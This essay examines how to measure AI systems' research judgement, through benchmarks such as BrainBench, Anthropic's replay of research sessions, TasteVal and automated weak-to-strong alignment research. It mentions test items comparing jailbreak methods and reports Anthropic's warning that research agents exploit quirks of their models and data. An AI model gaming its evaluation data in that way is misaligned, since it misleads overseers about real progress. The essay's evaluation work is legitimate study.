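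That difference could mean that models use patterns in research that people miss, or that they rely on cues unrelated to scientific judgement. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench, so a model can succeed without reading anything like the way a researcher does. BrainBench also doesn't test the choice between two ideas, because both versions describe the same experiment.

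Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, considered BrainBench too easy for this reason and designed a test that compares two competing ideas. A typical question describes two ways of getting a language model to break its safety rules and asks which will succeed more often on a set of benchmarks. Both ideas and their results come from the same conference paper, and the correct answer is the idea that won on more benchmarks. Wen and colleagues required at least three benchmarks and discarded ties.

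They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched for earlier papers and summarised them. On 1,585 newer, hand-checked pairs, the system was right 77 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 without the training scored 51.9 per cent, and other leading models of the time scored about the same.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than guessing, but this probably understates their ability. As with Tong and colleagues' Judge, an answer counted only if it was right with the options in both orders, so a model that guessed separately for each order would score 25 per cent. A guessing model would score 50 per cent only if it always kept the same answer when the order changed.

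The comparison with people used 45 pairs on language models. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and the majority answer counted.

| Judge | Correct answers out of 45 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9 |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0 |
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4 |

The system judged seven more pairs correctly than the experts' majority vote. If its errors were unrelated to the experts', a gap that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The experts were also close to guessing. On average, they agreed with their own majority 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for five people tossing coins. The system had learned from 6,000 examples with answers, but Wen and colleagues describe no such practice for the experts.

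A larger comparison would be feasible. About 155 pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size. If five experts judged each pair and each judgement took nine minutes, the work would take a little under 120 hours in total. The comparison would be fairer if the experts first practised on a few hundred older pairs and saw the answers.

Published results also have a bias that a system could learn. Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones, and they tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. A system might therefore score well by recognising which idea is the paper's own. Wen and colleagues checked for several shortcuts. Accuracy depended little on whether the newer idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. They also had a language model suggest features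 the system might favour, such as complicated mathematics, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3 per cent when the winner had more of the feature and 68.5 per cent when the loser did. Surface features may therefore have helped, but they can't account for most of the result.

The best protection against publication bias is to test on unpublished ideas. Wen and colleagues took 35 from an earlier study, about half written by an AI agent and half by researchers. Other researchers had already carried out the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system predicted whether each idea would beat a standard method and, excluding ties, was right on 21 of 33 (63.6 per cent). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time. If roughly two-thirds of the ideas had failed, always predicting failure would have scored about the same. The result is encouraging,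 but it doesn't establish that the system can judge unpublished ideas.

A 2026 successor, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan), uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark. A trained model with 8 billion parameters picked the better idea 77.1 per cent of the time, against 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without such training. Each question concerns a single benchmark, so a method's strength on one can't hide its weakness on another. But leaderboards compare methods from different papers, and the winner may have had a larger model or more computing power. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues used only pairs from the same paper.

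All these tests fix the problem in advance, so they measure experimental taste. A system might predict benchmark scores better than any expert and still be unable to tell which benchmarks are worth improving.

### Choices outside the record

A replay that tests problem selection must let the system choose among directions, which makes the historical record a serious limitation. Suppose a field had five possible directions in 2015, A to E. Research groups pursued A, B and C, which by 2025 had yielded 2, 6 and 1 units of value on a scale from 0 to 10. One laboratory chose B. An AI system given only 2015 knowledge chooses D, which no group pursued.

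The record contains no outcome for D, so the tester has to decide what to do with it.

| How the tester treats D | Result |
|---|---|
| Counts it as a failure | The laboratory wins by 6 units |
| Leaves the case out | No comparison |
| Makes the system choose again from A, B and C | A test of a different choice |
| Asks experts to estimate D's value | A test of agreement with experts |

The system's choice could be anywhere from 6 units worse than the laboratory's to 4 units better. IdeaTaste in effect counts D as a failure. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by offering only ideas that someone had tested.

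More cases don't solve the problem. Imagine 100 such choices in which the laboratories' directions averaged 4 units. The system chooses a recorded direction in 60 cases, and those average 4.5. If its other 40 choices have an average value of x, its overall average is

0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4x = 2.7 + 0.4x,

which could be anything from 2.7 to 6.7. The system is better than the laboratories only if x is above 3.25, and the record says nothing about x. If it had left the record in only 5 cases, its average would lie between about 4.3 and 4.8, and it would come out ahead whatever those five were worth. Replay can therefore identify a better chooser as long as it mostly picks directions that some group pursued. It can't evaluate a system whose advantage lies in seeing what everyone else missed.

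Statisticians can sometimes estimate the value of a rarely chosen option by giving more weight to the few cases where someone chose it. If a funder had picked directions partly by lottery and direction D had come up one time in twenty, each outcome for D would count twenty times. This doesn't work if nobody ever chose D, because there are no outcomes to weight.

Even recorded outcomes may mislead. A group may have pursued B because its members had promising early results or rare equipment, and B might have yielded much less for anyone else. Others may have tried D, failed and never published. A system that relies on the published record would then mistake D for a new opportunity.

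Waiting longer would fill in some of the missing outcomes. IdeaTaste covers only eight months of publications, which is too short for many ambitious projects to produce a paper. Researchers could keep the unmatched proposals and compare them with new papers every year to see whether the field eventually took up the same ideas and how well those ideas did. A system ahead of the field would have few matches at first and more later. Ideas that nobody ever took up would still have no outcome.

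### Leakage and training cut-offs

A replay is fair only if the system has no information about what happened after the chosen date. *Proof of Time*, a benchmark in which agents forecast citations, conference awards, researchers' later publications and leaderboard progress, gives every agent the same frozen evidence and no internet access. This stops an agent from looking up the answer, but it may still have learned the answer in training.

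Testers therefore rely on a model's training cut-off, the date its training data end. Wen and colleagues used only test pairs with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's cut-off of June 2024, and limited its search tool to papers from before then. Mule and colleagues were less strict in their main test, where they split ideas from the same years between training and testing. This allows the same kind of leakage as in Kale and colleagues' citation test. They also report good results on 705 pairs from other fields, taken from papers published in 2024 or later. But they used small open models such as Qwen3-8B, which came out in 2025 and may have seen some of those papers.

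Checking for leakage afterwards is difficult. Luo and colleagues looked for memorised abstracts by comparing how well a model predicted a text with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it, and found no sign of memorisation. However, for models whose training data they knew, the measure gave similar values for articles inside and outside the data. It could detect a famous speech a model had seen many times, but probably not a paper it had seen once. Their other check is more convincing. Models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, as they should have if leakage had helped, since the early abstracts were more likely to have circulated as preprints before training ended.

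IdeaTaste includes a similar check. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's training data end in March 2026, so they may include papers from January to March of that year but not later ones. Relative to the human level, the model matched the earlier papers better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Leakage could even lower this kind of score, because an agent told to propose something new may avoid ideas from a paper it has memorized.

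A model with an early cut-off reduces leakage but may also lack the knowledge that makes a system worth testing. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, whose data end in September 2021, on the same pairs as GPT-4.1, it reached only 53.7 per cent. With the newest models, there is hardly any history after the cut-off to test them on. Replaying a choice with ten years of consequences would require a model that knows nothing after 2016. Someone would have to train it from scratch on older text, and it would be a poor guide to what current systems can do.

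Zhong and colleagues plan to keep IdeaTaste running and compare proposals written now with papers that appear later. This eliminates leakage from training data, but it requires waiting for those papers, a delay that replay was meant to avoid.

### Hindsight in the question

Later knowledge can also enter through the question itself. For example, a test might ask a system to choose between two ways of editing genes with CRISPR, using only what people knew in 2011. The question reveals the most valuable step, which was to see that CRISPR could edit genes at all.

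BrainBench has a milder form of this problem. Scientists write an abstract after they know the results, and they choose background that leads up to them. An abstract that opens with the role of sleep in memory will probably report that sleep affected memory. Someone choosing the experiment would not have had that hint. The unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used have a similar weakness, because their descriptions came from reports written after the experiments. In IdeaTaste, the choice of areas is a hint, because people who pick automated research as an emerging field in 2026 already know that it grew.

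A commenter on *TastyBench* suggested a replay with a more clearly defined question, which was how best to defeat DiffPure. DiffPure is a defence for image classifiers that uses a generative model to remove an attacker's alterations from a picture. The tester would put the question to a model whose training ended just after DiffPure appeared. An evaluator would then compare the answer with DiffAttack, a later method that got past the defence, and rank models by how close their proposals came to it. People could take the same test if they had answered before DiffAttack appeared, or if they came from another field and didn't know about it.

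This would test whether a system can find a promising approach without a list of options. The tester would still choose the problem, and would be asking about DiffPure partly because somebody had found a way past it, which hints that an attack exists. Including defences that have never been broken would weaken that hint. *TastyBench* calls the proposal interesting but objects that it treats what people did as the best available answer.

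For this kind of question, though, testers can easily find out whether a different answer works better. Anyone with modest computing power can still try a new attack on DiffPure. Testers could run each proposed attack and score it by how often it fools the classifier, whether or not it resembles DiffAttack.

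## Replay inside real research sessions at Anthropic

A laboratory can also replay its own private records. These include dead ends that never reach a journal, and they show what a researcher knew at each point. Many of the decisions they record also have results within hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) includes such a replay. The article is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company planned to discuss the subject with lawmakers in the following months, so the replay's results may influence policy as well as research.

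### How the test worked

Anthropic used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude Code, its coding agent, on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing or why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher took a detour, following a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track. There were 129 of these moments.

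Various Claude models then received only the work from before the detour and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

Suppose a training run crashes every few hours. The researcher suspects a faulty processor and spends the afternoon moving the run to other machines, then discovers that a corrupted data file caused every crash. The model receives the logs from before the researcher began moving the run. If it suggests checking which file the run was reading at each crash, the judge will probably prefer its suggestion.

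Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, did so 64 per cent of the time. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 55 and 59 per cent.

Anthropic also measured a practical ceiling by scoring an "ideal" answer written by a model that had seen the whole session. The ceiling shows how high a score can go when the judge makes mistakes and some moments have no clearly better step. Even a perfect decision-maker would usually fall short of it, because they wouldn't know how the session turned out. If a crash has an 80 per cent chance of coming from one cause and a 20 per cent chance of coming from another, and both are equally easy to check, it makes sense to check the more likely one first. But when the less likely cause is responsible, the ideal answer will be to check that one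 first.

### Why a win rate above 50 per cent is not enough

Anthropic says the test "isn't a like-for-like comparison", because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Mythos Preview's 64 per cent is therefore not good evidence that its judgement is better than the researchers'.

Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 100 moments, we would expect the following.

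| | Researcher chooses well | Researcher chooses badly |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses well | 49 | 21 |
| Model chooses badly | 21 | 9 |

The model and the researcher are equally skilled. But if a tester keeps only the 30 moments when the researcher chose badly, the model wins at least 70 per cent of the comparisons, because it chose well in 21 of them. Both chose badly in the other nine. If the judge splits those evenly, the model's win rate rises to 85 per cent.

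Even a much worse model could win most of these comparisons. The next table keeps the researcher at 70 per cent and again splits ties evenly.

| How often the model chooses well | Win rate when the researcher chose badly | Win rate when the researcher chose well | Win rate over all moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 15% | 30% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 40% |
| 70% | 85% | 35% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 45% | 60% |

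On these assumptions, a model could score 64 per cent on the detours while making good choices less than half as often as the researchers. But Mythos Preview may not be that much worse, because researchers and models probably find many of the same moments hard. Suppose both choose well at 95 per cent of the easier half of moments and 45 per cent of the harder half. Both average 70 per cent, but most of the researchers' mistakes now come at hard moments, when the model often fails too. An equally skilled model would then win 75 per cent of the selected comparisons instead of 85. Random errors by the judge would bring the figure closer to 50. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so the 64 per cent could come from a model that is better than the researchers, worse or about the same.

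Bad luck adds to the problem. Anthropic identified the detours by what happened afterwards, so some may have been sensible choices that led nowhere. The model's good and bad luck should roughly cancel out over 129 moments, but the researchers' luck doesn't, because the test includes only those of their choices that turned out badly.

### When the researcher's move was strong

To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time, so it didn't simply favour whatever a model proposed.

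This doesn't show that the models have worse judgement, because the selection now favours the researchers. If "strong" means the best 40 per cent of a researcher's moves, an equally skilled model choosing independently would win 20 per cent of the time.

The two sets are more informative together. If every decision belonged to one of them, weighting each set by how often such decisions occur would remove the selection effect. Suppose that a share s of decisions are detours, and take 20 per cent as Mythos Preview's win rate on the rest. Its overall win rate would be

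0.64s + 0.20(1 − s),

which is above 50 per cent only if s is above 68 per cent. If the two kinds of decision were equally common, the model would win 42 per cent of the time. Experienced researchers are unlikely to go astray in two-thirds of their decisions, so on these figures Mythos Preview would probably lose to them overall. However, many real decisions are neither detours nor especially strong, and no one has measured how the models do on those.

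The check also gives a rough idea of how much the judge's bias could matter. In the worst case, the models should have lost all 127 comparisons, and the judge wrongly gave them a fifth. If the judge also wrongly gave Mythos Preview a fifth of the detours it should have lost, the model's true win rate on detours would be 55 per cent.

But the bias could be larger on the detours. When the researcher's move was strong, its success gave the judge an obvious reason to prefer it, but when the move failed, the judge had to predict how the alternative would have gone. That leaves more room for a Claude model to favour reasoning that resembles its own. The instructions may also affect the verdicts, since Sternlicht and colleagues found that a change of wording can reverse many of a model judge's verdicts. Anthropic could test for both problems by giving the same comparisons to human researchers and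 to another company's model.

### Steps that nobody took

Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so this replay also has missing counterfactuals. They are less of a problem when the session ends with a definite answer. In the crashing run example, the judge knows that a data file caused the crash and can tell whether the suggestion pointed towards it. But a model's poor benchmark score may have several causes, and the session may have found only one. The judge could then mistakenly reject a suggestion that would have led to another cause.

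The judge also sees the bugs and delays that came with the researcher's step, whereas the model's step is only a proposal. This could make the model's step look better even if the two ideas were equally good. Anthropic could often avoid this by restoring the computing session to an earlier state and having the same agent carry out both steps from there. The better step would be the one that solved the problem sooner. This would take a lot of compute for a large training run but little for much ordinary debugging.

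The researchers' choices weren't entirely their own either, because they were working with Claude, and its analysis may have led them into some of the detours. Opus 4.5 probably assisted in many of the sessions, since it was Anthropic's best model shortly before the sessions began. If so, selecting detours would also select moments when Opus 4.5 had been wrong, making its score too low relative to models that took no part.

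The test covers only decisions within one session, which is its most important limit for judging research directions. The researcher had already chosen the problem, so the test measures experimental taste. Anthropic argues that day-to-day research is largely a chain of such next-step decisions, which makes the test relevant to whether a model could run an investigation by itself. That argument is reasonable when the goal is fixed, but a researcher can make good decisions in every session for two years while working on a problem that isn't worth solving.

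Anthropic also chose only detours from which the session recovered. This excludes sessions that never got back on track, where better judgement might have helped most.

### Comparing one model with another

The test is more useful for comparing models with each other. They all face the same moments and human choices, so picking the researchers' weak moments raises every model's score. The gain of 13 percentage points from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview amounts to about 17 more wins. Even if the two models had faced separate sets of 129 moments, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time. Neighbouring scores differ by only five or six wins, too few to rank those models with any confidence.

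There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models got better at suggesting next steps, at least as judged by a Claude model. The size of the improvement is less certain. Opus 4.5 probably took part in the sessions, which may make the improvement look larger than it is. Using a Claude judge may have the same effect if the judge reasons more like the newer models than the older ones.

Anthropic says it used the researchers' choices as a baseline for comparing models over time. To compare the models with the researchers, it would have to pick moments without considering how the researcher's choice turned out. With a random sample, an equally skilled model would win half the time. But many steps in a session are routine, so the model and the researcher would often suggest the same thing. Keeping only the moments when they suggest different steps would be more efficient, as long as those moments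 are chosen before anyone looks at the ending. If the model truly won 55 per cent of these comparisons, the test would need about 780 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting its advantage.

### Anthropic's two readings

Anthropic says that humans are better at research taste for now, which includes judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. The article offers two readings of where this might lead.

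On the conservative reading, Claude never becomes good at choosing research directions. People keep doing that part, which Anthropic estimates is less than a tenth of the work, and Claude does the rest. Research would still speed up, because each person could direct far more of it.

On the other reading, taste is "just another AI capability", which models lack at first and later acquire. Anthropic compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, solving linguistic riddles and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people know and believe). Anthropic also says that every capability it can measure has so far followed the same upward curve.

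The replay gives some support to the second reading, but only for next steps within a problem. Anthropic also cites its automated weak-to-strong researchers, agents that designed their own experiments on a safety problem that people had chosen. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents' best method did not significantly improve a production model. In results that Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, models still agreed with experienced researchers on whole research proposals less often than other researchers did.

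Anthropic concedes that more computing power and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Further progress might then require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models. Anthropic considers this unlikely.

The article also responds to the objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude already does well. This argument supports the claim that AI research can advance quickly without much problem selection, but it doesn't show that Claude selects problems well. The rarity of important ideas also doesn't show how much they contribute. If a few ideas account for most of a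 field's progress, a small advantage in recognising them could matter more than a large advantage in everything else.

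## Small experiments under a fixed budget: TasteVal

Nobody carried out the next steps that Claude models suggested in Anthropic's replay, so a model judge had to guess how they would have turned out. When experiments are small enough, both people and models can run them, and the results can be compared. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for eight problems in AI research. Each attempt had the same computing budget, so neither side could win just by running more experiments. On average across the tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores with less than half the computing time.

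TasteVal measures only experimental taste, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems. They define this taste as efficiency, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time has twice the expert's taste. Experiments determine the scores, so a model can beat the experts.

### How a run works

The person or model under test, called the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs each experiment and reports what happened. The Coder is always Opus 4.8, which keeps most differences in programming skill out of the comparison. It is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

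Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they published a similar, unused task. In the published task, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text, with every language counting equally. An equal share would be about 55 million tokens per language, but the pool contains only 12 million in Zulu. The Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, how strictly to filter the other languages and which of these choices to test first.

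Each run has a budget of 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia processor, which covers both experiments and scoring. A run also ends after 120 hours of wall-clock time, including time spent thinking. The Researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final result comes from a hidden set.

Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks, with at least two on each. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline, whereas model results are averages over six attempts per task. Comparing the best human attempt with the average model attempt favours the humans.

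### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time, at the same score.

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run. A model that uses all 40 hours to reach a score the expert passed after 10 has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn then take the geometric mean of the multipliers over runs and tasks, so a multiplier of 2 on one task cancels out a multiplier of 0.5 on another.

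This doesn't work for very weak models. Any model that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier, however bad it is. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references (GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5) and compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date. They convert between references using models of intermediate ability, which they can compare with two references. For example, if a model has a multiplier of 2 relative to GPT-4 and 0.1 relative to the experts, the experts are 20 times as efficient as GPT-4. A weaker model that is 1.4 times as efficient as GPT-4 would then have a multiplier of 1.4/20 = 0.07 relative to the experts.

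The strongest models also need a conversion. Opus 5.5's closest reference is Opus 5, so its multiplier relative to the experts is partly indirect. The ratio between two references varied up to ninefold across tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the ratio separately for each task and included its uncertainty in their intervals.

The table shows results for some of the models. Final performance is scaled so that a deliberately crude solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

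| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
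| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are few tasks, and multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one task, so its result comes from seven. Its average of 2.3 doesn't mean that it would halve the computing time on a typical problem, because a few tasks can raise the average a lot. A model that was ten times as efficient as the experts on two of seven tasks, and equal to them on the other five, would have a multiplier of 1.9.

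Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any single multiplier. For the leading models at each point in time, the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Final performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

### Why the two trends differ

Research on a fixed problem usually brings quick gains at first and slow ones later. An expert might, for example, reach a score of 0.5 after 4 hours of computing, 0.8 after 10 and 1.0 after 40. The table shows the multipliers of three models that each use the full 40 hours.

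| Model's final score | Hours the expert needed to reach it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 1.00 |

A 60 per cent rise in the score, from 0.5 to 0.8, makes the multiplier 2.5 times as large, but a 25 per cent rise, from 0.8 to 1.0, makes it four times as large because the expert's curve is flatter there. If new models' scores keep doubling every 14.6 months, the multiplier will therefore grow faster as scores rise, doubling about every seven and a half months between 0.5 and 0.8 and in a little over two months between 0.8 and 1.0.

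The same thing happens above the expert's level. Suppose that the model's curve has the same shape as the expert's but lies higher by an amount Δ, and that each doubling of computing time adds g to the score. The model then reaches the expert's final score with a multiplier of

2^(Δ/g).

A lead of 0.05 gives a multiplier of 1.19 if each doubling adds 0.2, but a multiplier of 2 if each doubling adds 0.05. Opus 5.5's average lead of 0.14 and multiplier of 2.3 would fit a curve where each doubling adds about 0.12.

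Flattening curves could therefore explain part of the change in December 2025, when models were approaching the experts' level. Consistent with this, the multiplier doubled more slowly when Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short, before the curves had flattened as much. With budgets of 10 hours or more, though, the doubling time stayed within the original interval. The change in trend also appeared in most of their other checks, including one that compared every model directly with the experts. Flattening would produce the same pattern in a direct comparison, so that check doesn't count against this explanation.

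The compute multiplier is still a useful measure. If each further improvement takes twice as much computing time, a model that can provide it without the extra time is valuable to a laboratory with few processors. But the multiplier can double every three months while research results improve much more slowly. In the roughly nine months between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier grew about eightfold, while final performance rose by 63 per cent.

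### How people and models used the budget

Some of the experts' habits still looked better than the models'. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied when only the random seed changed, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. It also seldom abandoned an idea partway through, and it combined several training runs in one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

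Other differences suggest the experts may not have shown their full ability. An automated monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their proposals per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions left out details the Coder needed. Rejections fell by 69 per cent between the first and last ten hours of computing, so the experts were apparently still learning to work with the Coder. But rejected proposals used no computing time, which limits the harm to the experts' results.

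The models also had room to improve, because an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. In one experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. The model often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier became 1.38 times as large, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement.

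A researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result can save computing time by not running it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 earlier runs. They measured errors relative to the typical change in score between experiments. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61, while random variation in training and scoring limited the lowest possible error to about 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. Better prediction is therefore a plausible reason for their growing efficiency, although the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed.

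### Optimising a metric

TasteVal arguably measures skill at optimising a metric rather than research taste. Each task has a score that is quick to compute, contains little noise and closely resembles the final test. Researchers often lack such a score. Someone studying whether a model deceives its users must first decide what counts as deception and how to detect it, and a poor decision can make the later experiments worthless.

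Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They deliberately chose tasks easy to score, and they acknowledge that TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. They also attribute progress so far mainly to "shallow and moderate optimization" rather than new ideas. To look for new ideas, they had Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some followed a known recipe, others combined known components, and a few changed a component substantially. None contained a structural component new to the literature, nor did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

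But the experts didn't invent anything either, so the lack of invention doesn't distinguish the models from them. By the same classification, 20 per cent of the experts' final submissions followed known recipes, 72 per cent combined known components and 8 per cent modified a known component. The budget may explain this, since 40 hours on one processor leaves little time to recover from a failure, which makes combining proven methods a sensible strategy.

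To see how much the models depended on the metric, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks. The models were still told that a hidden score existed, but not how to calculate it, and had no validation data. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models usually built their own test sets. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled its guess at the hidden test data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the final score poorly.

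The models still made progress without the metric, but apparently only about half as efficiently. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts who set the baseline could see the metric. They would presumably have done worse without it, perhaps by as much as the models did. Until experts attempt these versions, we won't know whether models are particularly weak at choosing what to measure.

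These limits matter most when forecasters use the results. The AI Futures Model simulates how AI could speed up its own development. In some simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into the model, the share of such simulations rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it relies on three assumptions, none of which TasteVal tests: that the trend continues, that it applies at the scale of a frontier laboratory, and that problem selection improves as fast as experimental taste.

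### Whether small results hold at larger scale

AI laboratories usually try an idea on a small model before paying to use it on a large one. This saves money only if results on the small model predict results on the large one. They may not, because an idea can work by correcting a weakness that only small models have.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment that included a test of this kind. The research problem was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. It is a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

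PGR = (trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model at its best − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60, the strong model could score at most 80, and the weak model's guidance brings the strong model to 75, then the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75.

Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, sharing findings and code through a forum, and recovered 97 per cent. The copies' work cost about $18,000. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical.

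The gap between 23 and 97 per cent is large, but the agents also worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for seven days. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might compensate for a lack of taste. A comparison with equal computing time, like TasteVal's, would show how much of the agents' advantage remained.

The agents had developed their methods on chat tasks with small open models, the larger of which had 4 billion parameters. Their best method also recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding, about twice the human result for coding. Their second-best method recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made coding worse. The best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic warned that the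 agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

The failed transfer is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about small experiments in general. Anthropic tried only one idea on the large model and used a simple scoring method. The idea had also won a large search, so luck or quirks of the test had probably inflated its score. Anthropic didn't try any of the human researchers' methods on Sonnet 4, so we can't tell whether those would have transferred better.

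Later results are more encouraging. The improvements that Chen and colleagues reported carried over to somewhat larger models. In another experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct alignment failures in an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Agents can therefore do useful work on a production-size model. But Sonnet 5 apparently tested its solutions on the large model itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether small trials would have led to the same choice.

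For choosing between ideas, it matters more that small trials rank them correctly than that every gain persists at larger scale. Suppose idea A improves a small model by 5 points and a large one by 1, while idea B improves them by 2 and 4. Both ideas help at both scales, but a laboratory relying on the small trial would choose the wrong one. It could measure how often this happens by trying the same 30 ideas at both scales, including some that did badly in the small trial, and correlating the results. If it found a correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.73. This would show that small trials are informative but leave the degree uncertain. If half the ideas came from people and half from models, the laboratory could also check whether small trials overrate the models' ideas.

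### From a given problem to choosing one

Small trials would be little help in choosing a problem, even if they predicted larger results perfectly. A trial mainly shows whether an approach is likely to work, but the choice also depends on how much success would be worth. Suppose one direction has an 80 per cent chance of success and would be worth 1 unit if it succeeded, and another has a 20 per cent chance and would be worth 10. Early experiments will usually look better for the safer direction, although its expected value is 0.8 units, compared with 2 for the riskier one. Short trials also favour problems that give quick results over those that first require a year of building instruments or collecting data.

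The weak-to-strong experiment gives a little evidence about how well agents choose directions within a problem. Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion for where to start, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or changing the weight of each training example. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had. But Chen and colleagues found that starting from human-written ideas did not help their agents. These results are compatible if the suggestions helped by making the agents try different things, rather than because people knew which ideas were best.

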